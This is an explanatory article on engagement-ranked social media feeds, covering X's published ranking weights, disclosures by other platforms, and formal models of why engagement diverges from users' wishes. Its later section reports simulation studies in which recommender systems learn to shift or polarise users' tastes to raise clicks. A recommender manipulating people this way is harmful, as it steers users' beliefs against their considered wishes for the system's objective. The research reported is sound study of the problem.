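# Engagement-optimised recommendation feeds: user disempowerment and the sense of being manipulated

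## What an engagement-ranked feed is and what is said against it

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person from a pool too large to browse. It picks the next video on TikTok, the posts on a Facebook or X home screen, the suggestions beside a YouTube video and the rows of products on Amazon. The resulting stream is called a feed. Most large social platforms order it mainly by predicted engagement, an estimate of how likely the person is to watch, click, like, reply, share or come back. Engagement optimisation means ordering a feed to maximise predicted engagement. Critics say this takes control away from users and leaves many feeling manipulated, while companies answer that it gives users what they want.

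The usual yardstick is the chronological feed, which shows posts from accounts the person follows, newest first. It differs from a personalised feed in two respects, and a platform can change either one alone: which posts are eligible, and in what order they appear. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, gives the example of Instagram in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). Some years ago its feed held only posts from followed accounts, and the company still ranked them. X has two main feeds, as the R Street Institute (2025), a think tank, notes. One of them, "Following", keeps to accounts the user has chosen. In the other, "For You", only half of the candidate posts come from sources the user has opted in to see, according to Laura Edelson, Frances Haugen and Damon McCoy, in a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute.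 (Haugen is the former Facebook employee who leaked the company's internal documents in 2021.)

In Narayanan's account, the software predicts how a user will respond to a post from how similar users engaged with similar posts. It cuts the pool to a few hundred candidates, estimates how likely the person is to respond to each, sorts them by a formula that varies from company to company, and then adjusts the order so that one author or topic does not fill the screen. Most of the data is past behaviour. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, and skips half of the videos, leaves a record of more than half a million videos. Even so, by Narayanan's figures, people engage with fewer than one in a hundred recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over five in a hundred on TikTok.

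### Why companies want attention

Facebook and Instagram are free to use, and their owner, Meta, earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $60.8 billion for April to June 2026, of which $59.4 billion, about 98%, came from ads. About 3.6 billion people a day were using its apps in June. More time in the feed means more places to put an ad, though platforms charge for ads in different ways. Edelson and colleagues explain that video platforms such as YouTube and TikTok typically charge advertisers per view, which rewards long sessions, while Facebook and X more often charge for an action such as a click, which rewards active users. They conclude that feeds are "optimized to be good for advertisers first and users second".

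That claim is a little stronger than the money alone can support. A company that wears out its users loses its advertisers too. Narayanan reports a small example of this at Facebook, where sending people more notifications raised engagement at first, but over a year engagement fell. The interests of company and user overlap a good deal, and the dispute is about where they differ.

No company ranks posts by revenue directly. Nobody can tell how showing someone one post affects whether they still use the app a year later. Companies can measure engagement within seconds for every post, so they use it as a stand-in for these larger goals. This convenience also explains why platforms rely on behaviour and seldom ask users questions. YouTube's engineers wrote in 2016 that they trained their model on completed views rather than thumbs-ups or surveys because they had orders of magnitude more data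 on views.

### From friends' posts to strangers' videos

Amazon put the first widely known large-scale recommender online in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social platforms adopted recommenders later. Early Facebook and Twitter users saw little besides posts from accounts they had chosen. Then resharing let posts spread from person to person, and in the 2010s companies began to rank posts. TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance launched in 2016, went furthest, with a main feed that hardly depends on whom a user follows.

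An antitrust trial produced some of the best figures on how far feeds have shifted away from friends' posts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US regulator, accused Meta of holding a monopoly in social networking, and lost. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the judge in the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Americans spend only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at content from friends. Short videos by strangers have replaced most of that content. On TikTok, more than 70% of time goes to the For You page. The court did not attribute all of this to ranking. People post less in public than they used to, and their friend lists go out of date, so there are fewer friends' posts to show. Phones also now stream video cheaply, which gives feeds more to show in their place.

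### Wants, control and manipulation

A user might open a video app to find a bread recipe, watch it for twenty seconds, then spend two minutes on a clip of two strangers shouting at each other. Those two minutes are engagement, and the software records them whether or not she enjoyed the clip. If a friend later asks what she would like to see in the app, she says more baking and no shouting, which is her stated preference. Her revealed preference is what her behaviour suggests she wants, which in this case is more shouting.

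Revealed preference is the established idea in economics that what people do is often better evidence of what they want than what they say. *Compass* (2026), a paper on adjusting feeds to users' reflections, acknowledges that platforms build on this idea but objects that clicks and watch time reflect well-known cognitive biases, which makes them an imperfect proxy for interest. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, make the same point by distinguishing fast, automatic thinking from slow, reflective thinking; a feed that learns from swipes learns mostly from the fast kind.

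The stated preference of the woman with the bread recipe is not necessarily truer than her revealed one, though, because people like to sound serious when a researcher asks about their taste in news. To address this, Kim and colleagues had their participants design a feed for an invented person instead of for themselves.

Disempowerment is the loss of the ability to decide what to attend to, do or believe according to one's own considered wishes. A user who watches two minutes of people shouting has hardly lost that ability, but she has lost some of it if she presses "not interested" on every such clip for a month and the feed keeps showing them.

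Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. A shopping page whose "offer ends in ten minutes" clock restarts at every visit is a fairly clear case, since the clock hurries only buyers who do not know how it works. Perceived manipulation is a user's own sense of being steered. A man who sees three videos about divorce in the week he quarrels with his wife may feel that the app is manipulating him, but the feeling cannot tell him whether the software responded to what he watched late at night or everyone saw those videos that week. Manipulation can also go unnoticed, as it does when a buyer trusts the clock.

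### Four claims

eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026), an explainer by the news agency AFP, moves within a page from the hour that vanishes into scrolling, through "rabbit holes" (runs of ever more similar items that follow from a user's earlier viewing), to misogyny in Australian schools. Public argument about feeds often goes like this. It runs together at least four claims: that feeds show people things they would not choose on reflection, that people feel steered or out of control, that feeds make people spend more time than they want to, and that feeds change what people believe. Any of these can hold while another fails.

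To find out whether feeds show people what they would not choose on reflection, a researcher has to ask about particular posts, give people time to think, and compare the ranked feed with a different selection from the same pool. A poll on whether social media is good for society can't test this. Kim and colleagues did part of this work with 20 American users aged 19 to 24. The participants wanted high-quality news but often engaged with low-quality posts, as measured by the ratings company NewsGuard's reliability score for the source. When the participants built a feed for an invented reader, they judged it more satisfying than an engagement-maximising one. But the researchers wanted to learn how people explain the gap between what they want and what they engage with, so they left out four volunteers who showed no gap. The results therefore can't show how common the gap is. Even where it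 is real, the rest of the complaint need not follow. A man whose feed is full of celebrity feuds he would never ask for may glance at them for ten minutes, feel in control, and stop with his opinions unchanged.

Surveys and interviews are the right tools for learning whether people feel steered, because their own word on that is close to final. Edelson and colleagues mention users who feel manipulated by their feeds, and the common remark that someone has "poisoned" their YouTube algorithm by watching a few out-of-character videos. The second complaint is odd, since the person who makes it thinks she has plenty of influence over the feed and regrets how she used it. Surveys cannot establish that anyone has in fact steered these people. To show that, an investigator needs access to the system, or an experiment that changes it and tracks what users do.

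Testing the claim about time requires measuring both how long people stay and how long they wanted to stay, and the second measurement tends to be missing. *Compass* cites evidence on the first, that engagement-based feeds hold users longer than chronological ones. A woman who spends an evening watching woodworking videos may have meant to watch for ten minutes, in which case the feed took more of her time than she wanted to give, even if she stands by every video she saw. Or she may have had the evening free and been happy to spend it that way. Ranking may not be the only reason people stay longer. The experts AFP consulted point to never-ending feeds, unpredictable rewards and well-timed notifications, and a platform could add endless scrolling and notifications to a chronological feed as well.

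Belief is the hardest of the four to study. People seek out material that agrees with them, so a match between a person's feed and their views does not show which came first. The cleanest evidence comes from assigning people to different feeds at random and measuring their beliefs before and after. Much of the evidence in circulation is far weaker. Steven Roberts of Monash University told AFP that 70% of more than 2,600 Australian teachers in a national survey had seen, frequently or occasionally, the effect of "manosphere" influencers on students' attitudes. This is worrying, but a teacher cannot tell whether a boy met the influencer through a ranked feed, a search or a classmate. Belief could also shift with none of the other symptoms. For example, a resident's feed might carry somewhat more posts from one side of a local planning dispute for several months. She could like the posts, spend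 ten minutes a day on them, feel entirely free, and still come to oppose the new flats.

Disempowerment concerns attention, action and belief, which correspond roughly to the claims about reflection, time and belief, in that order. The feeling of being steered is separate. It may be a symptom of lost control, and is unpleasant either way, but it can occur without any loss of control and be absent even when the loss is large.

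### The case for personalisation

Platforms generally reply that nobody could use an unranked feed. There is far more material online that would interest a person than she has time to see, so some of it has to be filtered out. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it introduced its ranking algorithm, users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds, even though those posts came from accounts they had chosen to follow. Narayanan, a critic of engagement optimisation, thinks a chronological feed alone is no longer realistic for a mainstream platform. He argues that ranking also finds niche material that people could not find by following accounts. He lives in Princeton, New Jersey, which is too small to support its own restaurant reviewer, but TikTok can still show him videos about restaurants there. He adds that newest-first is itself an algorithm, and that it gives more space to accounts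 that post often, so one that posts twenty times a day takes up twenty times as much of the feed as one that posts once.

Users' behaviour seems to support the platforms. The FTC argued at trial that people tell Meta in surveys that they want more posts from friends, and that Meta ignores them. The District Court replied that users' actions suggest otherwise. When Facebook raised the amount of friends' content by 20% for some users and cut it by 20% for others, time on the app hardly changed in either group. When Instagram withheld Reels, its short videos from strangers, from a holdout group to measure the feature's effect, users with Reels spent 48% more time on the app than those without. The court saw this as a corporation "giving its customers what they want".

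The figures do not fully support that conclusion. If people spend the same time on Facebook whether they see more of their friends or less, Facebook could have followed the stated preference without losing much of that time, at least where friends had posted enough to fill the space. Meta's staff thought that in most cases they had not. For Reels, 48% more time is a very large effect, but time is the measure in dispute because it does not show whether people were glad of the extra minutes. The court did not need to settle that question to decide whether Meta held a monopoly.

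Most people seem to want to keep personalisation when asked directly. Lisa Harrison, a lecturer at Flinders University, told AFP about a six-country survey from 2025 with more than 6,000 respondents. Only a fifth of them would turn personalised recommendations off if they had the choice. She was commenting on an Australian plan to make platforms offer such a switch. The government released draft legislation for "targeted consultation" on 8 September 2026 (Scimex, *EXPERT REACTION*, 2026).

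These arguments don't settle how a feed should be ranked. The volume of posts is a reason to rank them somehow, but engagement is only one of several possible criteria. Narayanan complains that people who call for a return to chronological feeds confuse ranking in general with the one kind they have experienced, and defenders of the present system can be criticised for the same confusion. Respondents to Harrison's survey could choose only between personalised recommendations and none, so they could not choose a feed ranked by what they would later be glad to have seen.

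## How feeds choose: evidence from company documents and published code

Most large platforms keep the details of their ranking secret. X is a partial exception. It first published some of its code in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter. It released the code of a rebuilt system in January 2026 and, on 13 August 2026, added the weights, the numbers that set how much each kind of engagement counts. The evidence for TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram is thinner and consists of descriptions the companies wrote for the public, technical papers by their engineers, and leaks.

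### One refresh on X

Suppose a woman opens the For You feed on X. The software fetches the list of accounts she follows and her recent history of likes, replies, shares and so on. It then gathers candidate posts, mainly from two sources, which X (2026) calls Thunder and Phoenix in the notes to its code. Thunder holds recent posts in memory and returns those by accounts she follows. Phoenix searches posts by everyone else. It represents her and each post as long lists of numbers, with hers computed partly from her history, and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match hers. If people with histories like hers tend to engage with cycling posts, she will get cycling posts, even if she has never followed a cyclist.

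*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that traces the August code, puts the pool at a few thousand posts. Filters remove duplicates, posts she has already seen, posts by people she has blocked and posts containing words she has muted.

For each remaining post, a model adapted from Grok, the company's language model, then estimates the probability that the user will take each of many actions. These include liking, replying to or reposting the post, copying its link and following its author, as well as pressing "not interested" and muting, blocking or reporting the author. X's notes of May 2026 list fifteen such predictions. The August code has about sixty, by the blog's count, including an estimate of how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post.

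The software turns these predictions into a single number by multiplying each by its weight and adding up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the predicted probability of the first action, such as a like, and w₁ is the weight of that action. Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the probabilities and weights differ in kind. The probabilities are forecasts that can be right or wrong, while the weights are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth, which the company can change at any time.

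The software then adjusts these scores. If her favourite author has posted eight times that morning, the first post keeps its full score, the second gets 62.5% of it and the third about 44%, with later posts falling towards a floor of 25%. Posts by accounts she does not follow lose a quarter of their score, as do replies and reposts by accounts she follows. The software may also lift one post by a little-known author to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, which gives newcomers some way of finding readers.

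The top 50 posts then go through a visibility check for things like spam and gore, and 35 reach her screen. The check is much stricter for strangers' posts, because 26 of its rules don't apply to authors she follows. An author can therefore keep getting reactions from followers but stop reaching new readers. Antipov (2026) thinks this explains many of the sudden drops in views that puzzle people who post on X (*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article for the Russian site SecurityLab). Finally, the software inserts ads, and it can reorder the ranked posts so that ads appear only beside suitable ones.

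Whatever a user does after seeing her feed becomes part of her history, and platforms also train their models on such records. But her actions may not change the feed immediately. X, for example, stores her scored candidate posts for three minutes, and its software can reuse them if she refreshes within that time. Someone who presses "not interested" and refreshes at once may therefore see much the same feed and wrongly conclude that the button does nothing.

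### What the weights reward

In the weights that X published in 2023, a like counted 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. Take two invented posts competing for a place in the same feed. One is an agreeable photo of a harbour, and the model gives the user a 10% chance of liking it and a 0.5% chance of replying. The other is a sneer at people who cycle to work, with a 2% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. Ignoring every other action, the scores are:

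- harbour: 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 13.5 = 0.1175
- sneer: 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 13.5 = 0.415

The sneering post scores much higher, although the user is five times as likely to like the harbour post. A reply that the post's author engaged with counted for even more than an ordinary reply, 150 times as much as a like. The formula ignores what a reply would say. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an independent reading of the older code by ernests, concludes that the amplification of conflict on X is an unintended side effect of this omission. That seems a fair reading of the formula, though a company that sees the side effect and keeps the formula has chosen to accept it.

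The weights of August 2026 are different, as the figures that Antipov reports show.

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or sharing by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Pressing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
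| Reporting the post | −234 |

With a reply weight of 5, the harbour post scores 0.075 and the sneer 0.16, so the sneer's lead falls from about three and a half to one to about two to one. If the model also predicts a 0.2% chance that the user will press "not interested" on the sneer, and no chance of it on the harbour post, the sneer loses 0.0864 and drops to 0.0736, just below the harbour post. The formula can therefore lower the rank of a provocative post, provided the model predicts that this user will object and not merely argue. The August code adds 15 to the reply weight when the user and the author follow each other and the post is original. The sneer then scores 0.52, even with the "not interested" penalty, and the harbour post scores 0.15.

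The weights multiply the predicted probability that a user will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports it already has. On 14 August, X's engineers added a comment to the code to correct people who had calculated after the release that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). The average chance of a report is more than a thousand times lower than the average chance of a like, so reports need a very large weight to affect the score. If a user has a 2% chance of liking a post and a 0.001% chance of reporting it, the possible like adds 0.01 to the post's score and the possible report subtracts about 0.002.

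Whether a heavy weight on replies is bad depends on what kind of engagement replies are. Li and Gao treat them as thoughtful engagement, since a reply takes reading and writing while a like takes one tap. Among posts with the same total engagement in their 2024 US election dataset, replies made up 33% of the engagement on posts linking to low-credibility sources and 46% on posts linking to high-credibility ones. On those figures, a high reply weight helps the more reliable sources. But the same weight can also help a post that makes people angry, as the sneer at cyclists shows, because a furious reply takes effort too.

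Their own objection is to adding the predictions together. In a weighted sum, a large enough chance of likes and reposts can always make up for the absence of replies, whatever the weights. When they rebuilt the 2023 algorithm in a simulation, changing the weights hardly reduced the extra exposure of low-credibility posts and sometimes increased it. Holding back any post with few predicted replies or quotes did reduce it. Because the users were simulated, this result only justifies testing the rule on a real platform.

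One drawback of publishing weights is that people who want an audience can write for the formula. Within days of the August release, Social Media Today was advising brands to "optimize for re-sharing". A commentator called Mick wrote in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread on the latest code, that by early December X had begun to label posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, so that its software could ignore predictions of those responses when ranking the posts. He could not confirm that X had switched on the ranking change.

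### Why watch time is such a strong signal

Liking a post is a small, conscious decision that users don't make on most posts. Watch time needs no such decision, because everyone who sees a video watches it for some number of seconds, and even a number close to zero is a measurement.

TikTok's screen is well suited to this kind of measurement. It shows one video at a time and stays on it until the user swipes, so the software always records how long she was willing to watch, even if she never presses a button. Edelson and colleagues say the interface is designed to produce this feedback. When a page shows several posts at once, it is harder to tell which one is holding her attention.

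She cannot easily withhold this signal, and, as with the clip of strangers shouting, the record does not show whether she enjoyed what she watched. She may only have put the phone down to answer the door. Arvind Narayanan raised this problem in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute shortly after Twitter's 2023 release. He was glad that the formula seemed to leave out dwelling, or pausing on a post while scrolling. He argued that optimising for such signals promotes trashy content that people "can't help rubbernecking", even if they would never share it.

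X has since moved in the direction he warned about. Its August code gives each predicted second of viewing a weight of 0.004. Even this small weight can matter, because predicted seconds can add up to well over 1, the maximum for a probability. In the example with August's weights, the sneer outscored the harbour by 0.085, and about 21 extra seconds of expected viewing would add the same amount. This calculation applies the published weight directly, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that the model may rescale its predictions first. Still, anyone who lingers over posts she dislikes is probably causing X to show her more of them.

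Watch time is the feed input that bears most directly on users' control, because users can decide not to like an angry post more easily than they can decide how long they look at it.

### What other companies disclose

Facebook uses the same general design. Meta describes four steps in how it ranks posts from friends, groups and pages. The system first gathers all the new posts a user could see, then uses thousands of "signals" to predict which will interest her most. Some signals are things she did on purpose, like commenting on a page's post, while others are inferred from her behaviour. The description is accurate in outline, but a reader can't use it to work out why one post ranked above another.

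*How Facebook Fills the Feed* recounts a *Washington Post* analysis of leaked internal documents, which showed that Facebook gave posts points and changed over the years how much emojis, videos and subject matter counted. Edelson and colleagues add that Facebook's ranking takes account of what other people are likely to do if the user reshares a post, so a post can rank higher for her partly because of the engagement it would draw from her friends. They also cite leaked TikTok documents on "heating", in which staff boost chosen videos into the For You feed until they reach a certain number of views. A heated video need not match anything in a viewer's record, so people who wonder why TikTok has shown them something will not always find the explanation in their own behaviour.

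Technical papers show what engineers count as success. *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) describes a new way of finding candidate videos that TikTok, not X, has put into use. In tests on live users, two launches together raised engagement with the kind of content the system was meant to find by 4.1%. The second launch raised overall engagement by 0.0111%, a statistically significant increase of about one unit in nine thousand. A company that can detect changes this small can keep thousands of them, each too slight for a user to notice. These results measure only engagement, so they don't show whether anyone liked the app better afterwards.

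YouTube aims for what it calls "valued watchtime". For each video, its system predicts how long the user will watch and combines this with an estimate of how much she will value having watched. Clicks and watch time alone cannot provide that estimate, so platforms have to ask users. Some do run user studies, though Edelson and colleagues know of none that asks after every item. X also has a place for a survey, at the twelfth position in the feed. A company can use a few answers to train a model that predicts what other users would have said, but then most users' satisfaction is only estimated from their behaviour. The effect of these surveys depends on how much weight they get relative to watch time, and a platform can truthfully say that it uses surveys while giving them hardly any weight.

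Large language models may make feeds harder to inspect. Luka Bekavac and Simon Mayer of the University of St. Gallen quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying the company is merging such models with the systems behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examines what happened when X did something similar.

### What published code leaves out

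Bekavac and Mayer examined the roughly 615,000 lines of code that X released in 2025, tracing each decision from the finished feed back to the data behind it. In 13 places they could trace no further because X had not published something, such as a model, a list of labels or a setting. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the least open to inspection. For some of these, the code showed only that X's software sends a post to Grok and gets labels back, not how Grok chooses them. The release also contained code that the system no longer uses, which could easily mislead a casual reader.

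The August 2026 release includes the weights, an important omission from the older code. In 2023 Twitter left the formula out of the code because the company changed it too often, and published it separately. The weights have changed since August, so the table above is already slightly out of date. According to Mick, the penalty for "not interested" had grown from 43.2 to 55.72 by early December, and the weight of a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708.

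Even an up-to-date list of weights is not enough to calculate a post's score, because each weight is multiplied by a probability from a model that X trained on its users' behaviour. Narayanan argues that platforms generally cannot release such models or their training data without exposing private information. He also thinks the data matters much more than the code, since two different algorithms trained on the same data will behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, X's vice-president of product, Keith Coleman, described the ranker as something "you can even run yourself outside the company". For this, X supplies a miniature trained model, synthetic data and scaled-down settings. An engineer can use these to see how the ranker works, but not to find out why a particular user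 saw a particular post.

The same limit applies to bias. If a rule favours certain accounts, readers can find it in the code, as they did in 2023 with a boost for paying subscribers. X now says it has removed every hand-written feature and most rules of thumb, and leaves the model to learn from engagement. *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, a comment by the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, observes that any bias would now be in the trained model and not visible in the code. Checking for it requires audits that measure what the feed shows.

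Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that Elon Musk, X's owner, promised in July 2026 to invite third parties to check this. The check would be useful because some of the switches are outside the published files.

Code is weakest as evidence about effects on people. In 2023, Twitter's boost for paying subscribers multiplied their posts' scores by between two and four, but Narayanan explains that the resulting gain in readers could be smaller than twofold or larger than fourfold. A higher score shows a post to some extra users, and their reactions change what the software predicts for others. Measuring the effect requires giving the boost to some accounts and not to others and counting the readers, which only Twitter could do in 2023.

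## Formal models of why engagement and users' wishes come apart

X's published weights show what its feed rewards, but not whether users are better off for it. Researchers use formal models to work out how an engagement-maximising feed would affect people, given certain assumptions about how they behave. These models show what would have to be true for the feeds' critics to be right, but we need data to tell whether it is true of TikTok or YouTube.

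### One user, two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that aims only to make its users happy but misjudges what they want because it can observe only their behaviour. The paper introduces the model by comparing the platform to a party host. A guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips, so the host concludes that she loves them and refills it, while she is hoping that someone will take the bowl away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad.

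Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. After each item, if it appealed to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. The reflective self decides only if the item didn't appeal to the impulsive self. Disempowerment has a fairly exact meaning here, since it grows with the share of decisions that the impulsive self makes. The reflective self's wishes count as the person's real ones, an assumption that could be disputed by anyone who thinks people judge their own amusements too harshly.

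A simplified version shows the problem with very little arithmetic. Suppose a session ends at the first item that fails to trigger the impulse. If each item triggers it with probability p, the average session is 1/(1 − p) items long. Suppose also that the time an item takes would be worth 1 to the user if she spent it elsewhere. Now compare two feeds (Feed X has nothing to do with the company):

- Feed X: each item is worth 0.8 and p is 0.9. She sees 10 items and loses 0.2 on each, for a net value of −2.
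- Feed Y: each item is worth 1.5 and p is 0.5. She sees 2 items and gains 0.5 on each, for a net value of +1.

A company that maximises engagement compares ten items with two and picks Feed X. The loss appears nowhere in its records.

This example needs a user who does not see the loss coming. In the full model the reflective self forecasts the value of a visit correctly on average, so she would never open Feed X. The full model also gives her a number of items that she really wants, 1/(1 − q) on average. After that, further items are worth nothing to her, but impulse keeps her for another p/(1 − p) of them. If v is the value of an item she wants, and time is again worth 1 per item, then:

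items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

If v is 1.5, she wants ten items, and p is 0.5, she sees eleven items and gets a net value of 4. The company can lengthen her session to fifteen items in two ways. It can find material that holds her genuine interest for fourteen items, which raises the net value to 6. Or it can find more compulsive material that raises p to five sixths, so that she stays for five items she did not want and the net value falls to 0.

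If p rises any further, a visit leaves her worse off than not visiting, so she quits. The company sees her sessions grow from eleven items to fifteen before she deletes the app. Kleinberg and colleagues call quitting in this way going "cold turkey". They prove that when a platform can vary only p, the setting that maximises engagement gives the user a net value of exactly zero, so she is no better or worse off than she would be without the app.

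A high p can arise without anyone aiming for it, because software that trains on behaviour learns mostly from quick reactions. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) also argues this.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging feed is not the best one for the user, it is more compulsive than the best feed, or it holds the user's interest for longer with items that are worth less, or both. A simple repair spread over eight videos is an example of the second case. If no item is very compulsive and all are worth about the same, maximising engagement comes close to maximising value. A platform could look for signs of which case it is in, for example by suggesting a break. Users who still want the content will probably carry on, while those held only by impulse will tend to leave, so many departures would point to compulsive content.

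Later work has changed the details. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), the reflective self decides whether to engage with each recommendation and the impulsive self decides for how long. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, instead model which item a person picks. They give every item an "enrichment", its real value to the user, and a "temptation", its pull at the moment of choice, and assume that people choose by a weighted mix of the two. One of the three once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. Users would likewise pass over a feed of only enriching items, so the proposed recommender picks the item with the best expected result after allowing for the chance that the user will choose something else. Sometimes it may be best to recommend nothing, as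 for a student with an exam the next morning.

Anwar and colleagues tested this method on simulated users and on MovieLens, a collection of real film ratings, and it beat methods that ignore temptation. The test is limited because it assumes that people give enrichment more weight when they rate a film than when they choose one, and because no viewer received the recommendations. Anwar and colleagues also think their model suits YouTube and Netflix better than X or Instagram, where people consume a post almost as soon as they see it.

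### Feeds that change what people want

In the models so far, the user's wishes stay the same and the company misreads them. But a feed can also change what a user wants through what it shows them. This is called preference shift.

Suppose a news app shows a man one story a day for two days. He has a 0.5 chance of clicking on calm news each day. His chance of clicking on an outraged story is 0.4 on the first day, but if he has already seen one, it rises to 0.8 on the second. If engineers reward the software for each day's clicks separately, it shows him calm news on both days, for an expected total of 1.0 clicks. If they reward it for the total over both days, it shows him outrage twice, which loses 0.1 expected clicks on the first day but gains 0.3 on the second, for a total of 1.2.

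Training that favours whatever collected the most clicks over two days is enough to cause this, even if no one intends it and the software has no concept of outrage or of the man's character. Philosophers disagree about whether unintended steering counts as manipulation.

The click totals in this example don't show that the user has been harmed. If the feed had given him a taste for chamber music instead of outrage, the totals would be the same, but most people would call the change education. Training the software to maximise only the next click removes the incentive to change his taste, but his taste can still change. If the software randomly shows him an outraged story on the first day, the story will shift his taste enough to make outrage the better choice for getting a click on the second.

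Three papers from 2020 to 2022 developed this idea using simulated users. They are more useful as history of the subject than as evidence about today's feeds.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, noted that software can predict clicks more accurately either by getting better at prediction or by making users more predictable. Software that trains on one click at a time mostly doesn't learn to do the second, because the benefit comes later. The researchers then added an outer loop that ran many copies of the software side by side and periodically replaced the worst performers with duplicates of the best. A copy that happened to have made its users more predictable scored well and was duplicated. In a simulated news feed, the outer loop raised accuracy sooner and changed readers' interests faster and further. The simulated readers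 were built to be open to influence, so the finding concerns training methods rather than readers. The researchers also tried rotating the copies among groups of users, so that no copy would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in two very simple test problems but failed in the news feed.

A company's ordinary product testing may also act as an outer loop. Platforms with more than ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of industry and academic experts. When staff keep a version because people were using the app more by the end of the test, they select for whatever caused the increase, which could include changes in users' tastes. This argument goes beyond Krueger and colleagues' experiment, which involved no human engineers.

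Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error to maximise reward over time. By their definition, a recommender exploits "user tampering" when it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations did not affect preferences. The definition does not refer to intention, and an outsider could apply it only by running the training twice.

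Their simulation had five users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and software that recommended 30 articles to each user, drawn from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. They assumed, based on research on real social media users, that articles from the opposing side push people further towards their own side. With left-wing users, the software spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked, and spent the second half on left-wing articles, which they now clicked more than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist, whom the simulation gave no way to polarise, got centrist articles.

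A much simpler recommender, which chose at random for the first third of the session and then used only the most successful source, earned a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this alarming, because training kept arriving at the polarising strategy when a fairly harmless one would have done about as well. It is also mildly reassuring, because a company in that position could give up the polarising strategy without losing much. They describe their simulation as highly abstract, and its user sees only 30 items from three sources, far fewer than a real user does.

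*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to restrain such systems. A company would first use past records to predict how a new recommender would change people's tastes. It would then penalise the recommender during training if the predicted changes strayed too far from those the company considers safe. The paper used two baselines for safety, the tastes users had at the start and the tastes they would have developed if the feed had shown them items at random. The table gives the results for simulated users.

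| Goal of training | Engagement | Value by starting tastes | Value by random-feed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that maximised long-term engagement got the most engagement, but the items users ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by their initial tastes. The penalty fixed this but lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call that loss slight, but it is almost 30%, and companies that measure gains in hundredths of a percent are unlikely to accept it voluntarily.

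Neither yardstick is quite right. A person whose tastes never changed would be missing something, as the researchers accept, and a random feed is a strange stand-in for life without a recommender. The researchers also chose a setting in which a recommender trained over the long term would benefit from shifting users' tastes, and wrote that nobody had yet measured how much this happens in practice.

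### A field test with real users

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment on a large short-video platform. The company wanted people to use the app less late at night. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it raised the ranking of videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed, for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, those users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%. The increase lasted several weeks after the campaign ended.

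The paper's explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they would have watched. Because it seldom showed them any, it had little data showing that they liked such videos. The campaign supplied that data, and the recommender then showed those users more celebrity videos. The experiment shows that software can turn a temporary change into a lasting one that nobody wanted, even when staff are aiming for the opposite.

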